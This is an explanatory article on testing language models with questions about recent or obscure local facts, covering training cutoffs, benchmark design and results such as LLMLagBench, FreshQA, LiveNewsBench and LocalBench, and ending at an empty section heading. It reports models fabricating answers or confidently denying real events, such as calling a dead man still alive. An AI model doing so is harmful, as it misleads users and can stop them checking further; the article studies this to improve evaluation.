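# Testing AI Models on Recent and Local Facts Beyond Their Training Data

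## What it means for a question to lie beyond a model's training data

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, following patterns learned from a very large collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to look up facts. Some questions have answers that the model could not have learned in training, because the event happened last week or because almost nobody wrote about it. Testers ask such questions to see whether a system looks up the answer, replies that it doesn't have one, or makes one up. To interpret the replies, a tester needs some idea of what the model learned in training and when that training stopped.

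### How facts get into a model

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of web pages, books and other text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right word more likely. If enough documents give Canberra as the capital of Australia, these adjustments add up, and the model can later name the capital without access to those documents. Researchers have studied this process by planting invented facts in training text. According to the summary of that work in *Facts in Stats* (2025), a model learns a fact through many tiny updates and gradually loses it unless the text repeats it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), which used models of 360 million parameters, very small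 by current standards, accuracy on an invented fact rose steeply over about the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

A shorter stage, post-training, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and sometimes replies "I don't know". When training ends, the parameters stop changing. The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 as that model's cutoff. A model answers closed-book when it uses only what it learned in training, with no search or other tools.

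With search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and software copies text from them into the model's input beside the user's question before the model replies. The model's parameters don't change, so the new fact is available only while the text remains in the input. Anthropic's *Models overview* warns developers that an administrator can disable search, so the same model name in a test may refer to a system with search or one without it.

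Developers can also give a model news directly. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the training cutoff for Claude Opus 5. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two other models for nearly three weeks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a passage from Opus 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before each conversation. In it, Anthropic describes the suspension and instructs the model not to deny that it happened.

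A model may not use the facts it needs even when they are in its input. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, invented events for 2030 to 2035 and supplied the relevant facts to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model still declined to answer 72.53% of the time, and its accuracy averaged 17.09%.

### Why an answer may be missing

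The simplest reason a question can lie beyond a model's training data is that it concerns something too recent. A model with an April 2026 cutoff has no record of who won an election in October 2026, and rewording the question will not provide one.

A fact can also be decades old but obscure. A county surveyor's name may appear on only two pages, while the French president's appears on millions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia alone. These models correctly answered 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together in the text, compared with 7.4% of all questions.

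Larger models store far more facts, but a model can store a fact without being able to produce it on request. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage by giving a model the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name and having it fill in the rest. They tested recall with ordinary questions about the same fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts by this measure, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning through intermediate steps. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. A wrong answer about something obscure may therefore mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it did but the question failed to elicit it. All of the facts tested came from Wikipedia, so these results may not hold for local sources such as a parish council's minutes.

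A question can also lie beyond a model's training data because its answer has changed. When a tax rule changes or a mayor resigns, the old answer often appears in years of text and the new one in only a few weeks' worth. Further training on updated documents does not reliably fix this. In the experiments in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models only temporarily learned updates about frequently mentioned places, and learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned ones.

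### One question and six replies

Suppose that Ruth Calloway, mayor of the fictional town of Alder Creek, resigned in the summer of 2026, and her deputy, Dana Whitlock, won a special election that October. A tester asks a model with an April 2026 cutoff who won. The reference answer, which the test's writers consider correct, is Dana Whitlock.

| Reply | What happened | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
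| "Dana Whitlock, according to the town clerk's results page." | Correct after search | 1 |
| "Dana Whitlock." | Correct by guess: the training data named her as deputy mayor | 1 |
| "Ruth Calloway." | Outdated: she was mayor when training ended | 0 |
| "Martin Hale, with 54% of the vote." | Fabricated: no such candidate stood | 0 |
| "Alder Creek held no mayoral election in 2026." | Denial that the event happened | 0 |
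| "I don't know who won that election." | Abstention | 0 |

Fabrication here means a specific factual statement that the model presents as true without evidence or knowledge to support it. By that definition, the answer "Dana Whitlock" is a fabrication even though it happened to be correct. Abstention means declining to answer. Which errors are possible depends on the question. Zheng and colleagues point out that an answer can be outdated only if it concerns something that existed before and has changed, so a model without the facts about a brand-new typhoon can only fabricate or abstain.

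These problems appear in real tests. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, looser US standards and expressed no doubt, although the European Union had made 15 µg/dL its limit in February 2024. A model that guesses the winner of a tennis semi-final has an even chance of being right. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues also note that a model asked when George Foreman died, which was on 21 March 2025, might reply that he "is still alive as of 2025". Such a denial may do more harm than an obvious error, since it gives the user a reason to stop looking.

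A plain accuracy score counts correct replies and gives wrong answers and abstentions the same zero. Pęzik and colleagues describe two related models that illustrate the problem. One, derived from Mistral Small 3.2 by further training, earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its cutoff and no marks on 81.4%. The original Mistral model declined nearly every question about 2025 and got all 15 of its attempted answers wrong. The derived model has the higher accuracy, but its lead consists of lucky guesses and grading mistakes. The scoring rule has to set how heavily to penalize a wrong answer compared with an abstention.

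### Where the cutoff really lies

Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz built LLMLagBench to measure a model's training cutoff by testing the model, without relying on the date its developer publishes. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped each day's reports by story, and had a language model draft 8,415 questions. They checked every draft by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. They discarded questions whose answers a model could work out in advance, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

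Each tested model answers every question and is told to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. Another language model, called the judge model, compares each reply with the reference answer and scores it 0, 1 or 2. On a sample of 500 questions, the judge model's scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). A separate pass counts refusals.

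The researchers then line the scores up by date and look for changepoints, the places where the average shifts abruptly. Their algorithm, PELT, chooses cuts that minimize the total of how poorly a flat average fits the scores within each stretch of time and a fixed penalty for each cut. Suppose ten scores, in date order, are 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A single average of 1 fits them poorly, with squared distances that add up to 8. Cutting after the fifth score gives averages of 1.8 and 0.2 and reduces the squared distances to 1.6. With a penalty of 2 per cut, the total falls from 8 to 3.6. A further cut next to the stray 1 among the early scores would reduce the squared distances by only about 0.13 and add another penalty of 2, so the algorithm doesn't make it. For the same reason, an occasional lucky guess after the cutoff has little effect on the estimate.

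The table compares some of the results with the developers' declared dates. The figures for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the public leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, as of August 2026. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the questions stop in October 2025, too early to find the cutoff of a model like GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected drops |
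|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June 2024, October 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

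Gemini 3 Pro comes close to the textbook pattern of a sharp drop, with a monthly average of 1.57 for November 2024, 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January. GPT-5's scores fall more gradually, from 1.86 for May 2024 to 0.91 for July, 0.51 for September, the last month before its declared cutoff, and 0.03 for December. A tester who relied on the declared date would treat August 2024 as covered by the training data, although the model's score for that month was already less than half its spring level. The scores of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, drop ten months before its declared cutoff.

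Thin coverage probably explains part of the decline, since people go on writing about an event for years and the last months before a cutoff have had the least time to be written about. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a study of models trained only on historical writing, predictions about dated events begin to worsen shortly before the cutoff, which hints at this effect. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes the end of a model's training data from its "reliable knowledge cutoff." For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *The next generation of Claude Models* gives July 2025 for the first and January 2025 for the second. Anthropic's published dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 conflict: the April 2026 version of *Models overview* lists training data up to January 2026 and reliable knowledge up to August 2025, while the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of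 the training data. Google (2026) puts Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff in January 2025 and adds that it may update models after that date.

The early drops need another explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model had its main training on data ending in early 2023 and was later trained on a smaller amount of newer text. Developers do train models in stages on different data. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model with public pretraining data. They found that the year it treated as the present moved forward by two years between its first and second pretraining stages.

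At least eleven models in the LLMLagBench results, from nine developers, show their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. It is unlikely that all nine developers ended a training stage then. A web source they all used may have less material from that point, or the questions may get harder. Harder questions could explain why Claude Opus 4.5 also dips from 1.71 to 1.11 between February and March 2023, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly move. Late drops like Gemini 3 Pro's are much more reliable evidence of a cutoff than these early ones.

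Newly collected training data can also contain a lot of old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) took monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and looked for the month whose wording a model predicted best. For the RedPajama models, whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, the best match was 2019. They found that recent web crawls contain many old pages and that the filters meant to remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly, so older versions outnumber the current one.

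### What such questions are for

Testers use questions beyond a model's training data partly to limit memorised answers. The questions in a static benchmark, a test that stays the same after publication, get into later training data, and a model may then reproduce an answer that it was supposed to work out. Questions about last week's events avoid this for a time, which is why live benchmarks regularly replace their questions. Models are poor at ignoring everything after a certain date when instructed to, so such an instruction does not make old questions an adequate substitute. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told Llama 3.3 70B to behave as if its knowledge ended in or before the year of a historical event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model gave the required "no" 72% of the time on average with the basic instruction and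 89.5% with their best prompt.

Testers also use these questions to evaluate a system's search. If the answer appeared only after the training cutoff, a correct reply suggests that the system found and read a page. Running the same questions closed-book, without search, shows how often the model guesses correctly.

The remaining purpose is to test whether a model can recognise where its own knowledge stops. On LLMLagBench questions from after each model's last detected drop in scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% and Gemma 3 4B only 13%. Models' statements about their own cutoffs are unreliable. When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the drop in its scores. A model also needs some estimate of today's date to recognise a question as recent, and van Adrichem and colleagues found that this estimate has two loosely connected parts: the year the model names when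 asked, and the year implied by its grammar, such as whether it continues "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will". Stating a different year in the prompt changed the named year in 94.6% of trials but the year implied by grammar in only 1.7%, so a developer who writes today's date into the system prompt may correct the model's answer to "what year is it?" but little else.

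## How questions are built from current news

News articles are a convenient source of facts from after a training cutoff because each one is dated. Turning an article into a usable test question is harder, because the question has to make sense to someone who never saw the article, and its answer has to stay correct at least until the test is over.

### Two early designs

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) took its questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and the British edition of The Week, each of which had about ten multiple-choice questions. The researchers used a script to collect them. Every Saturday at 3 a.m. GMT, they posted about thirty questions with the top search results for each, and they accepted answers from any system until the next batch appeared. By June 2023, after a year, they had tested systems on 1,470 questions.

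Journalists write these quizzes for readers who follow the news, so most of the questions are simple. Using Google, the researchers answered 96.7% of a sample of 300 correctly. About 12% of the questions did not need recent information. For example, one included the news that Microsoft had just retired Internet Explorer, but the answer was the year the browser first appeared. Other questions make sense only in the week of the quiz, so a tester who reuses them has to supply the date. One from 8 July 2022 was about which head of state had announced his resignation "this week". The expected answer was Boris Johnson, although he was a prime minister, not a head of state.

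For the FreshQA test in *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) instead kept the same 600 questions and updated the answers. Researchers and paid freelancers wrote the questions, which fall into four categories, to resemble search engine queries.

| Category | What defines it | Subject of an example question | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | The answer almost never changes | The breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II famously kept | Pembroke Welsh Corgi |
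| Slow-changing | The answer changes over several years | The number of vehicle models Tesla offers | Five |
| Fast-changing | The answer changes within a year or less | The latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a board-game award | *Dorfromantik* |
| False-premise | The question assumes something untrue | The round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open | He was not allowed to play |

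Each question has a date for its next review. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. As of October 2024, the project's page, *FreshLLMs*, still offered weekly updates. A question can move between categories. For example, a question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse had a false premise in 2023, but would become fast-changing if he married again.

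Even when a question's answer has been updated, a model may not need recent information to get it right. Vu and colleagues point out that the television series *Succession*, the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama when they wrote, had also won in 2020. A model trained in 2021 could therefore name the latest winner from old information.

Some answers change daily, too often to update by hand. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes a test that stores a short program in place of each answer. When a question is about "yesterday" or the past seven days, the program works out the dates, opens a particular website and computes the answer from its contents. If the website's owner rearranges the page, the program may stop working or return the wrong number.

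### LiveNewsBench: models write, a person checks

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) uses language models for most of the writing. As of February 2026, the process starts with Wikipedia's archive of current events, which summarises major news day by day. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query, and a search engine looks for articles from about 100 approved outlets. The search runs from three days before the event to eleven days after it. The researchers add any news articles that Wikipedia cites and download archived copies of all the articles. GPT-4.1 then discards articles that aren't about the event, which leaves an average of 5.3 per event.

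A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, reads each group of articles, drafts several questions with answers and chooses the best. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to write questions that nobody could answer from a single article, to quote the sentences that support its answer, and to skip the event if the articles won't support a good question. One of the good examples they give it asks how many payloads the two lunar landers aboard a SpaceX rocket carried in January 2025 (16). A bad one asks what Jamaica's hourly minimum wage would be in US dollars if the prime minister kept his promise to double it, which a model that learned the old wage and the exchange rate in training can work out without reading any news.

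At least one of the "good" examples has a similar weakness. The question is which former member of Donald Trump's legal team, while acting deputy attorney general, called for an investigation into a particular sheriff. Anyone who knows who held that post in early 2025 can answer "Emil Bove" without having heard of the sheriff.

GPT-5.1 next receives the question and the articles, without the drafted answer, and answers the question again. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree. This catches careless mistakes, but the same model may misread a sentence the same way twice. Zhang and colleagues decided against using a different model for the second reading because other models often failed to find the correct answer and would have eliminated the hardest questions. GPT-5.1 then checks each remaining question against the guidelines, which the researchers reword to make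 the model less likely to repeat its earlier reasoning.

Finally, one of the researchers accepts or rejects each question, without editing it, until 200 have been accepted. This reviewer rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed all the automatic checks. A researcher from outside the project reviewed 100 questions and rejected 19%, and the two reviewers agreed on 92%. Roughly one in six automatically approved questions has a fault that a careful reader would notice. Those faults seem to have little effect on comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues ran six models on the full test of 340 questions, and the models ranked in the same order as on the 200 reviewed questions.

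The whole release cost about $700. It contains more than 1,100 questions, but only those about November and December 2025 are part of the test. Developers can use the older ones to train and tune search systems. Zhang and colleagues have promised to publish new questions every quarter, and to keep reviewing a portion by hand for at least two years.

GPT-5.1 has to avoid questions that someone could answer with knowledge from before early 2025 (the instructions variously give January, March and April). This rule is looser than it seems, because the events in the test happened in November and December, and a question passes even if its answer had already appeared in an article that summer.

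### LiveBrowseComp: people write, and look for older sources

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) consists of 335 human-written questions, each of which depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the test was built. The questions imitate those in BrowseComp, a static benchmark of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. A BrowseComp question describes its target through obscure clues, and identifying the target usually takes many searches.

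The questions are built from six continuously updated databases, which cover world news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. The developers first remove any event whose main facts were knowable more than 90 days earlier. They then try to remove famous events, because companies can add major news to a model within days through further training. For world news, a language model scores each article for prominence, and the filters reduce 459,000 articles to about 1,000 that are neither junk nor headline news. For films, the scoring favours titles with few votes and no box-office revenue.

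The scoring for some other sources favours major events instead. A match earns points for being a final or drawing a crowd above 50,000, and an earthquake earns the most points for size at magnitude 7 or more. Questions from these databases may therefore be about better-known events than the rest. A last filter removes answers that are still changing, such as a film's total earnings while it is in cinemas.

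Annotators had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions before they could write their own. Each annotator starts from one event and writes a question whose answer does not appear in the first three pages of search results, recording every page used. One question is based on the March 2026 release of *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary. Solvers must name a film whose director also plays the lead, using two production companies as clues. One company is named after a budgeting method from the 1970s in which every budget starts from zero, and the other has a five-letter name.

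Other people then review the question. They follow the writer's record to confirm the answer, and have four models attempt the question eight times each to look for other answers. If any of those also fits every clue, they remove the question. Three more people then try to solve it, and the question is rejected if any of them succeeds within 30 minutes. Reviewers also search for an older page that could replace each page from the past 90 days. If they can replace every recent page with one that serves equally well, they discard the question.

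This procedure requires a recent clue but not a recent answer. One published example starts with a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of a related one (2020). A model might guess a year correctly, but this is rare across the whole test. Every model that the developers tried without search scored below 2%, compared with up to 21.5% on LiveNewsBench. Writing the questions takes a lot of skilled work, and the developers acknowledge that each one is expensive and that the method would be difficult to scale up.

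### OKBench: a new test every day

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds questions without human involvement so that anyone can produce a new test on any day. Its software collects articles published in the past 24 hours by about 30 English-language outlets. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article, with wrong options that resemble the right one. The same model then discards questions that mention "the article", give unclear dates or identify people vaguely. On 22 March 2025, this produced 2,350 questions for about $4.21, or less than a fifth of a cent each, compared with about 60 cents each for LiveNewsBench.

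Li and colleagues had PhD students check samples of the output. All 100 answers the students examined matched the source article, and they judged 92% of 200 questions to be clear. But the automatic checks don't cover whether a fact is new, and some of the questions are about old facts. One question from the day after George Foreman's death was about when he was born, and the students rejected it. Li and colleagues' list of examples includes a question about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957). The format also gives a model with no relevant knowledge a one-in-four chance of being right.

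### From a news item to a question

Most of the faults that these checks look for can arise from a single short report. Here is an invented one from Alder Creek, the fictional town whose deputy mayor won October's special election:

> **17 November 2026.** Alder Creek's town council voted 5–2 on Tuesday to buy the old Harlow cannery for $1.34 million and turn it into a library. Mayor Dana Whitlock called the price a bargain. A petition against the purchase has 212 signatures so far.

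A question built from a news report should be hard to guess, make sense without the report, and have an answer that won't change. "Did the council approve the mayor's library plan?" is easy to guess. A model that knows nothing about Alder Creek has an even chance of being right, and probably better, since councils approve most of what reaches a vote. Someone without the report also can't tell which council or plan the question means. "How many people have signed the petition against the Alder Creek library?" is harder to guess, but the number may change by next week, and a system that finds the latest figure would then be marked wrong.

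A better question is, "What price did Alder Creek's town council agree to pay for the former Harlow cannery in its vote on 17 November 2026?" It identifies the place, the building and the vote, and the answer will still be $1.34 million even if the sale falls through. If several towns are called Alder Creek, the writer should add the state. The writer should also search older pages for the price, because an agenda from March might already have listed it.

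Making the question harder to research can also make it easier to guess. A writer could ask which councillor voted against the purchase after serving on the committee that recommended it. Finding the answer requires this week's report and an earlier one about the committee. But the council has only seven members, so a model that can list them and picks one at random has a one-in-seven chance of being right.

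### How the tests age

Many of the events in these tests now fall before the training cutoffs of newer models. The documentary in the LiveBrowseComp example came out about two months before GPT-6 Astra's cutoff, and the events in LiveNewsBench's test happened at least four months before Claude Opus 5's. These models may still lack the more obscure facts, but testers can no longer use the dates to rule out answers from memory.

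Models can answer many FreshQA questions from memory. In April 2023, the best model that Vu and colleagues tested without search answered 46.4% of the questions correctly under their more lenient grading. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% when Zhang and colleagues ran a recent version of the test without search. The two studies used different answers and graders, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a test on which a model can score this well from memory is a poor measure of its ability to search.

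A system's accuracy can also change as the web changes. Kasai and colleagues asked GPT-3 the same quiz questions at different times after publication, with fresh search results each time. Its accuracy held steady or improved for about a day and then fell substantially. Search can also inflate a system's score, because people sometimes post a test's answers online, where the system can find them, as Chen, Ma and colleagues point out in *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026). On the website Hugging Face alone, researchers found leaked answers to 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult static benchmark.

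A live benchmark also goes out of date if its maintainers stop adding questions. *NeoQA* (2025) reports that the RealTime QA data end on 12 January 2024. It extends them through September 2024 with another 660 questions, collected from the same news sites' old quizzes using the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Stanford AIMS Lab's undated database entry, *RealTime QA*, lists the test as saturated, which usually means the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

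### Refreshing, archiving and freezing

Testers have three main ways to deal with ageing questions. The first is to keep replacing them. This is the most realistic of the three, since the facts are new to current models and the systems search the same web as their users, but results from different months are hard to compare. If a model scores 70% in January and its successor 80% in June, the June questions may have been easier. To compare the two models, a tester has to run both on the same questions at about the same time. Kasai and colleagues accept later runs if the system uses only information that was available in the original week, but that is difficult to guarantee with an ordinary search engine.

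The second is to archive pages. LiveNewsBench uses archived copies of articles, so its developers can check a disputed answer after a newspaper has edited or deleted the original. But the systems under test still use a live search engine, whose index and ranking change, so the same model may get a different score next month on identical questions. Li and colleagues preserve more by giving each OKBench test a signature that records the model, its settings and the time of creation, and by asking anyone who reports a score to share the questions as well. They also release the news articles collected each day, although publishers still hold the copyright.

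The third is to replace the web with a frozen document collection. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus this way from OpenAI's BrowseComp. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it find pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and searching for replacements where necessary. To make the search difficult, the researchers also split each question into about seven simpler queries, ran these through Google and added the results to the collection. Most of these pages look relevant but don't help answer the question. The collection has 100,195 documents.

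With such a collection, two laboratories can run the same search a year apart and get the same pages. They can also change one part of a system at a time. When Chen and colleagues replaced a basic keyword search with a stronger method, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% on the same questions and documents. A commercial search engine with a secret ranking method would not allow this comparison. Searches are also cheap because they run on the tester's own computers. *CAFE* (2026), a study of how to train search systems, notes that live search is closer to real browsing, but its changing results make controlled comparisons difficult.

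The collection contains only text, so it lacks the interactive pages, images and videos that account for much of the web's difficulty. The researchers also dropped about a third of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, leaving 830. They removed questions for which o3 offered no usable evidence, those with pages they couldn't download and those that failed human review. Researchers have since made frozen collections more realistic. *BCP-Link* restores 63,371 links between the documents, so a system can follow them from page to page, and *CORE* (November 2026) runs BrowseComp-Plus questions on a collection of 553 million web documents.

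A collection's size does not help with recent facts. Another collection in that study is a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023, which is before the training cutoff of every current leading model. BrowseComp-Plus has the same problem, since its questions have been public since 2025. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 could answer 26% of them without any documents, and suspect it may have been trained on them.

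A tester can save the news along with each new test, as Li and colleagues do, so that fresh questions come with a frozen collection to search. So far this has made the search too easy. When they supplied only the top result of a keyword search over one day's articles, even the small Llama 3.1 8B answered 90% of the questions correctly. On the web, a search would have to find the same article among years of older reports, copies and commentary. A more realistic version would save a large sample of the web with every new set of questions, which would cost far more than OKBench's $4.21 a day.

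## Questions about local facts and recent scientific results

A local fact can remain unknown to models for decades because hardly anyone wrote it down. A model may get a new scientific result wrong because thousands of older pages give an answer that used to be right. Both kinds of question are a harder test of a system's search than questions about last week's headlines.

### Why an old local fact can be hard to find

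Suppose a tester asks who was surveyor of the fictional town of Alder Creek in 1994. A model is unlikely to have learned such a rarely mentioned name. Searching may not help either, because a search engine may have no text to match if the town clerk scanned the council minutes as images, and the local newspaper's archive may require a subscription.

The best page may also be in a language the system didn't search in. English Wikipedia is much larger than Basque Wikipedia, but *BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) points out that articles about Basque traditions, literature and music tend to be more detailed in Basque.

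Local questions can also be ambiguous because places share names. In *LOCALBENCH*, Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026) gave the model that wrote their questions some good examples to imitate. One was "Which consulting firm was hired in June 2025 to evaluate the zoning in Athens?", but Georgia, Ohio and Texas each have an Athens. A system might accurately report what a page says about the wrong one and receive no credit.

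Facts about local services often change without news coverage. A town may move a polling place and only update the address on its website, while newsletters and business directories still list the old one. A question about where to vote therefore needs the state, the date of the election and the voter's district. The tester should also confirm that a person can find the answer online. Otherwise, a wrong answer from a system with search is weak evidence of how well it searches.

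### LocalBench: questions about US counties

LocalBench, the test that Gao and colleagues built, is a static benchmark of 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 US states. The questions come from three types of source:

- **Official statistics (6,120 questions).** The researchers chose 34 measures, including the average journey to work, the number of public libraries and the share of cropland that farmers fertilise. They applied them to 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural counties. Half of the questions ask for a number and half ask for a comparison between counties.
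- **Local Reddit forums (4,000 questions).** These draw on discussions from January 2024 to March 2025.
- **Local news (4,662 questions).** The articles date from April 2020 to December 2021.

The news questions are about events that happened well before the tested models' training cutoffs, so they test obscure facts rather than recent ones. The researchers took the statistics only from the 681 counties, out of more than 3,000, that had complete data for all 34 measures. This probably excluded many of the places with the least written about them.

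OpenAI's o3 model wrote the Reddit and news questions. A smaller model then rejected any that were subjective, unclear or not specific to the county, and o3 made up to three attempts to replace each rejected question. On a sample of 500 questions, the smaller model's decisions closely matched those of two human annotators.

Even so, some of the examples that o3 had to imitate are weak. One question is which fungus linked to bird droppings had raised health concerns in Honolulu. *Cryptococcus* and *Histoplasma* are both well known for growing in bird droppings, so a model that has never read about Honolulu has a good chance of guessing correctly. Another is which city programme in Broomfield, Colorado, was in its "contract phase" in March 2024, but a city may have several programmes at that stage.

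Gao and colleagues tested eleven models closed-book and two of them again with search. They counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 2% of the official figure. GPT-4o-mini graded the other answers, which they call narrative, and its grades matched those of human annotators on 96% of 200 answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Narrative, closed-book | Narrative, with search | Numerical, closed-book | Numerical, with search |
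|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 56.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 35.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7 | not tested | 8.4 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2 | not tested | 7.5 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | not tested | 7.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | not tested | 6.2 | not tested |
| Five Qwen3 models | 22.9–28.0 | not tested | 2.2–6.6 | not tested |

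Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Search affected the two models very differently. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 4.3 percentage points on narrative questions and nothing on numerical ones, while GPT-4.1 lost 11.4 points on narrative questions and gained 9.3 on numerical ones. The paper's abstract reports a 13.6-point gain from search for Gemini, but that figure matches the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it.

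GPT-4.1's loss is only partly due to abstaining more often. It answered every narrative question without search and 92.9% with search, so the extra abstentions can explain at most 7.1 of the 11.4 points. The rest must come from questions it attempted and got wrong. Gao and colleagues suggest that some models are worse at ignoring irrelevant pages and at handling pages that conflict with what they learned in training. The pages each system found would help test this explanation, but they were not published.

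The numerical scores are so low partly because the answers rarely appear in ordinary prose. A county's average commute in 2022 is one cell in a large government table, and a search may instead find a summary page with another year's figure. The 2% rule is also much stricter for some measures than for others. If a county has four libraries, an answer of five is wrong. But one of the 34 measures is the median year in which homeowners moved in, and 2% of 2010 is about 40 years, so a model could answer 1990 and be marked correct. If the numerical questions cover the measures evenly, this one could contribute up to about three percentage points to a model's score, almost half of GPT-4.1's 6.2% without search.

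Gao and colleagues think the low scores point to a limitation in how the models are built, because larger models did not consistently do better. On narrative questions, the largest Qwen3 model scored 27.3%, and a model less than a tenth its size scored 27.5%. But on numerical questions, the largest of the five scored highest. Most of the numerical questions also require looking up a figure rather than reasoning about one. GPT-4.1's score more than doubled when it could search, which suggests that missing information was a large part of the problem.

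### A test in Basque and English

BertaQA, an earlier test, offers more direct evidence that a model's knowledge of local facts depends on its training text. It has 4,756 multiple-choice questions, each with three options. About half are about the Basque Country, such as one on the birthplace of a champion of pelota, the local ball game. The rest cover subjects of wider interest, such as who composed the James Bond soundtracks. The questions come from Basque websites, and professional translators produced an English version.

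When Etxaniz and colleagues asked the questions in English in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo answered 91.7% of the general questions correctly but only 72.2% of the Basque ones. Claude 3 Opus had almost the same scores. The real gap is wider, because random guesses among three options are right a third of the time. If GPT-4 Turbo guessed at random on the questions it couldn't otherwise answer, it answered 87.5% of the general questions and 58.3% of the Basque ones without guessing, a gap of 29 points instead of 19.5.

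The researchers then compared Meta's Llama 2 70B with a version trained further on Basque text, mostly news. On English questions, the further training raised the score on Basque subjects from 49.2% to 62.6% and lowered the score on general subjects from 77.7% to 73.6%. The model's design and size were unchanged, so the gain came from the added text, and the model could use much of what it learned in Basque to answer in English. The transfer was incomplete, since the retrained model did slightly better on Basque subjects when the questions were in Basque (64.9%) and slightly better on general subjects when they were in English.

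Etxaniz and colleagues also searched the web for answers to 50 local questions that both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had missed. They found 24 fairly easily. Others took several searches or a search in Basque, and some searches led to a wrong answer or none. Some answers had changed since the questions were written, as can happen with questions about when a television programme is on. One question classed as local is about the number of species of echidna, a mammal from Australia and New Guinea. The options are eight, five and three, but zoologists generally recognise four living species.

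Tests on Hindi news also find lower accuracy than on English news, so the language of the sources matters for recent facts as well.

### When a new result contradicts the old pages

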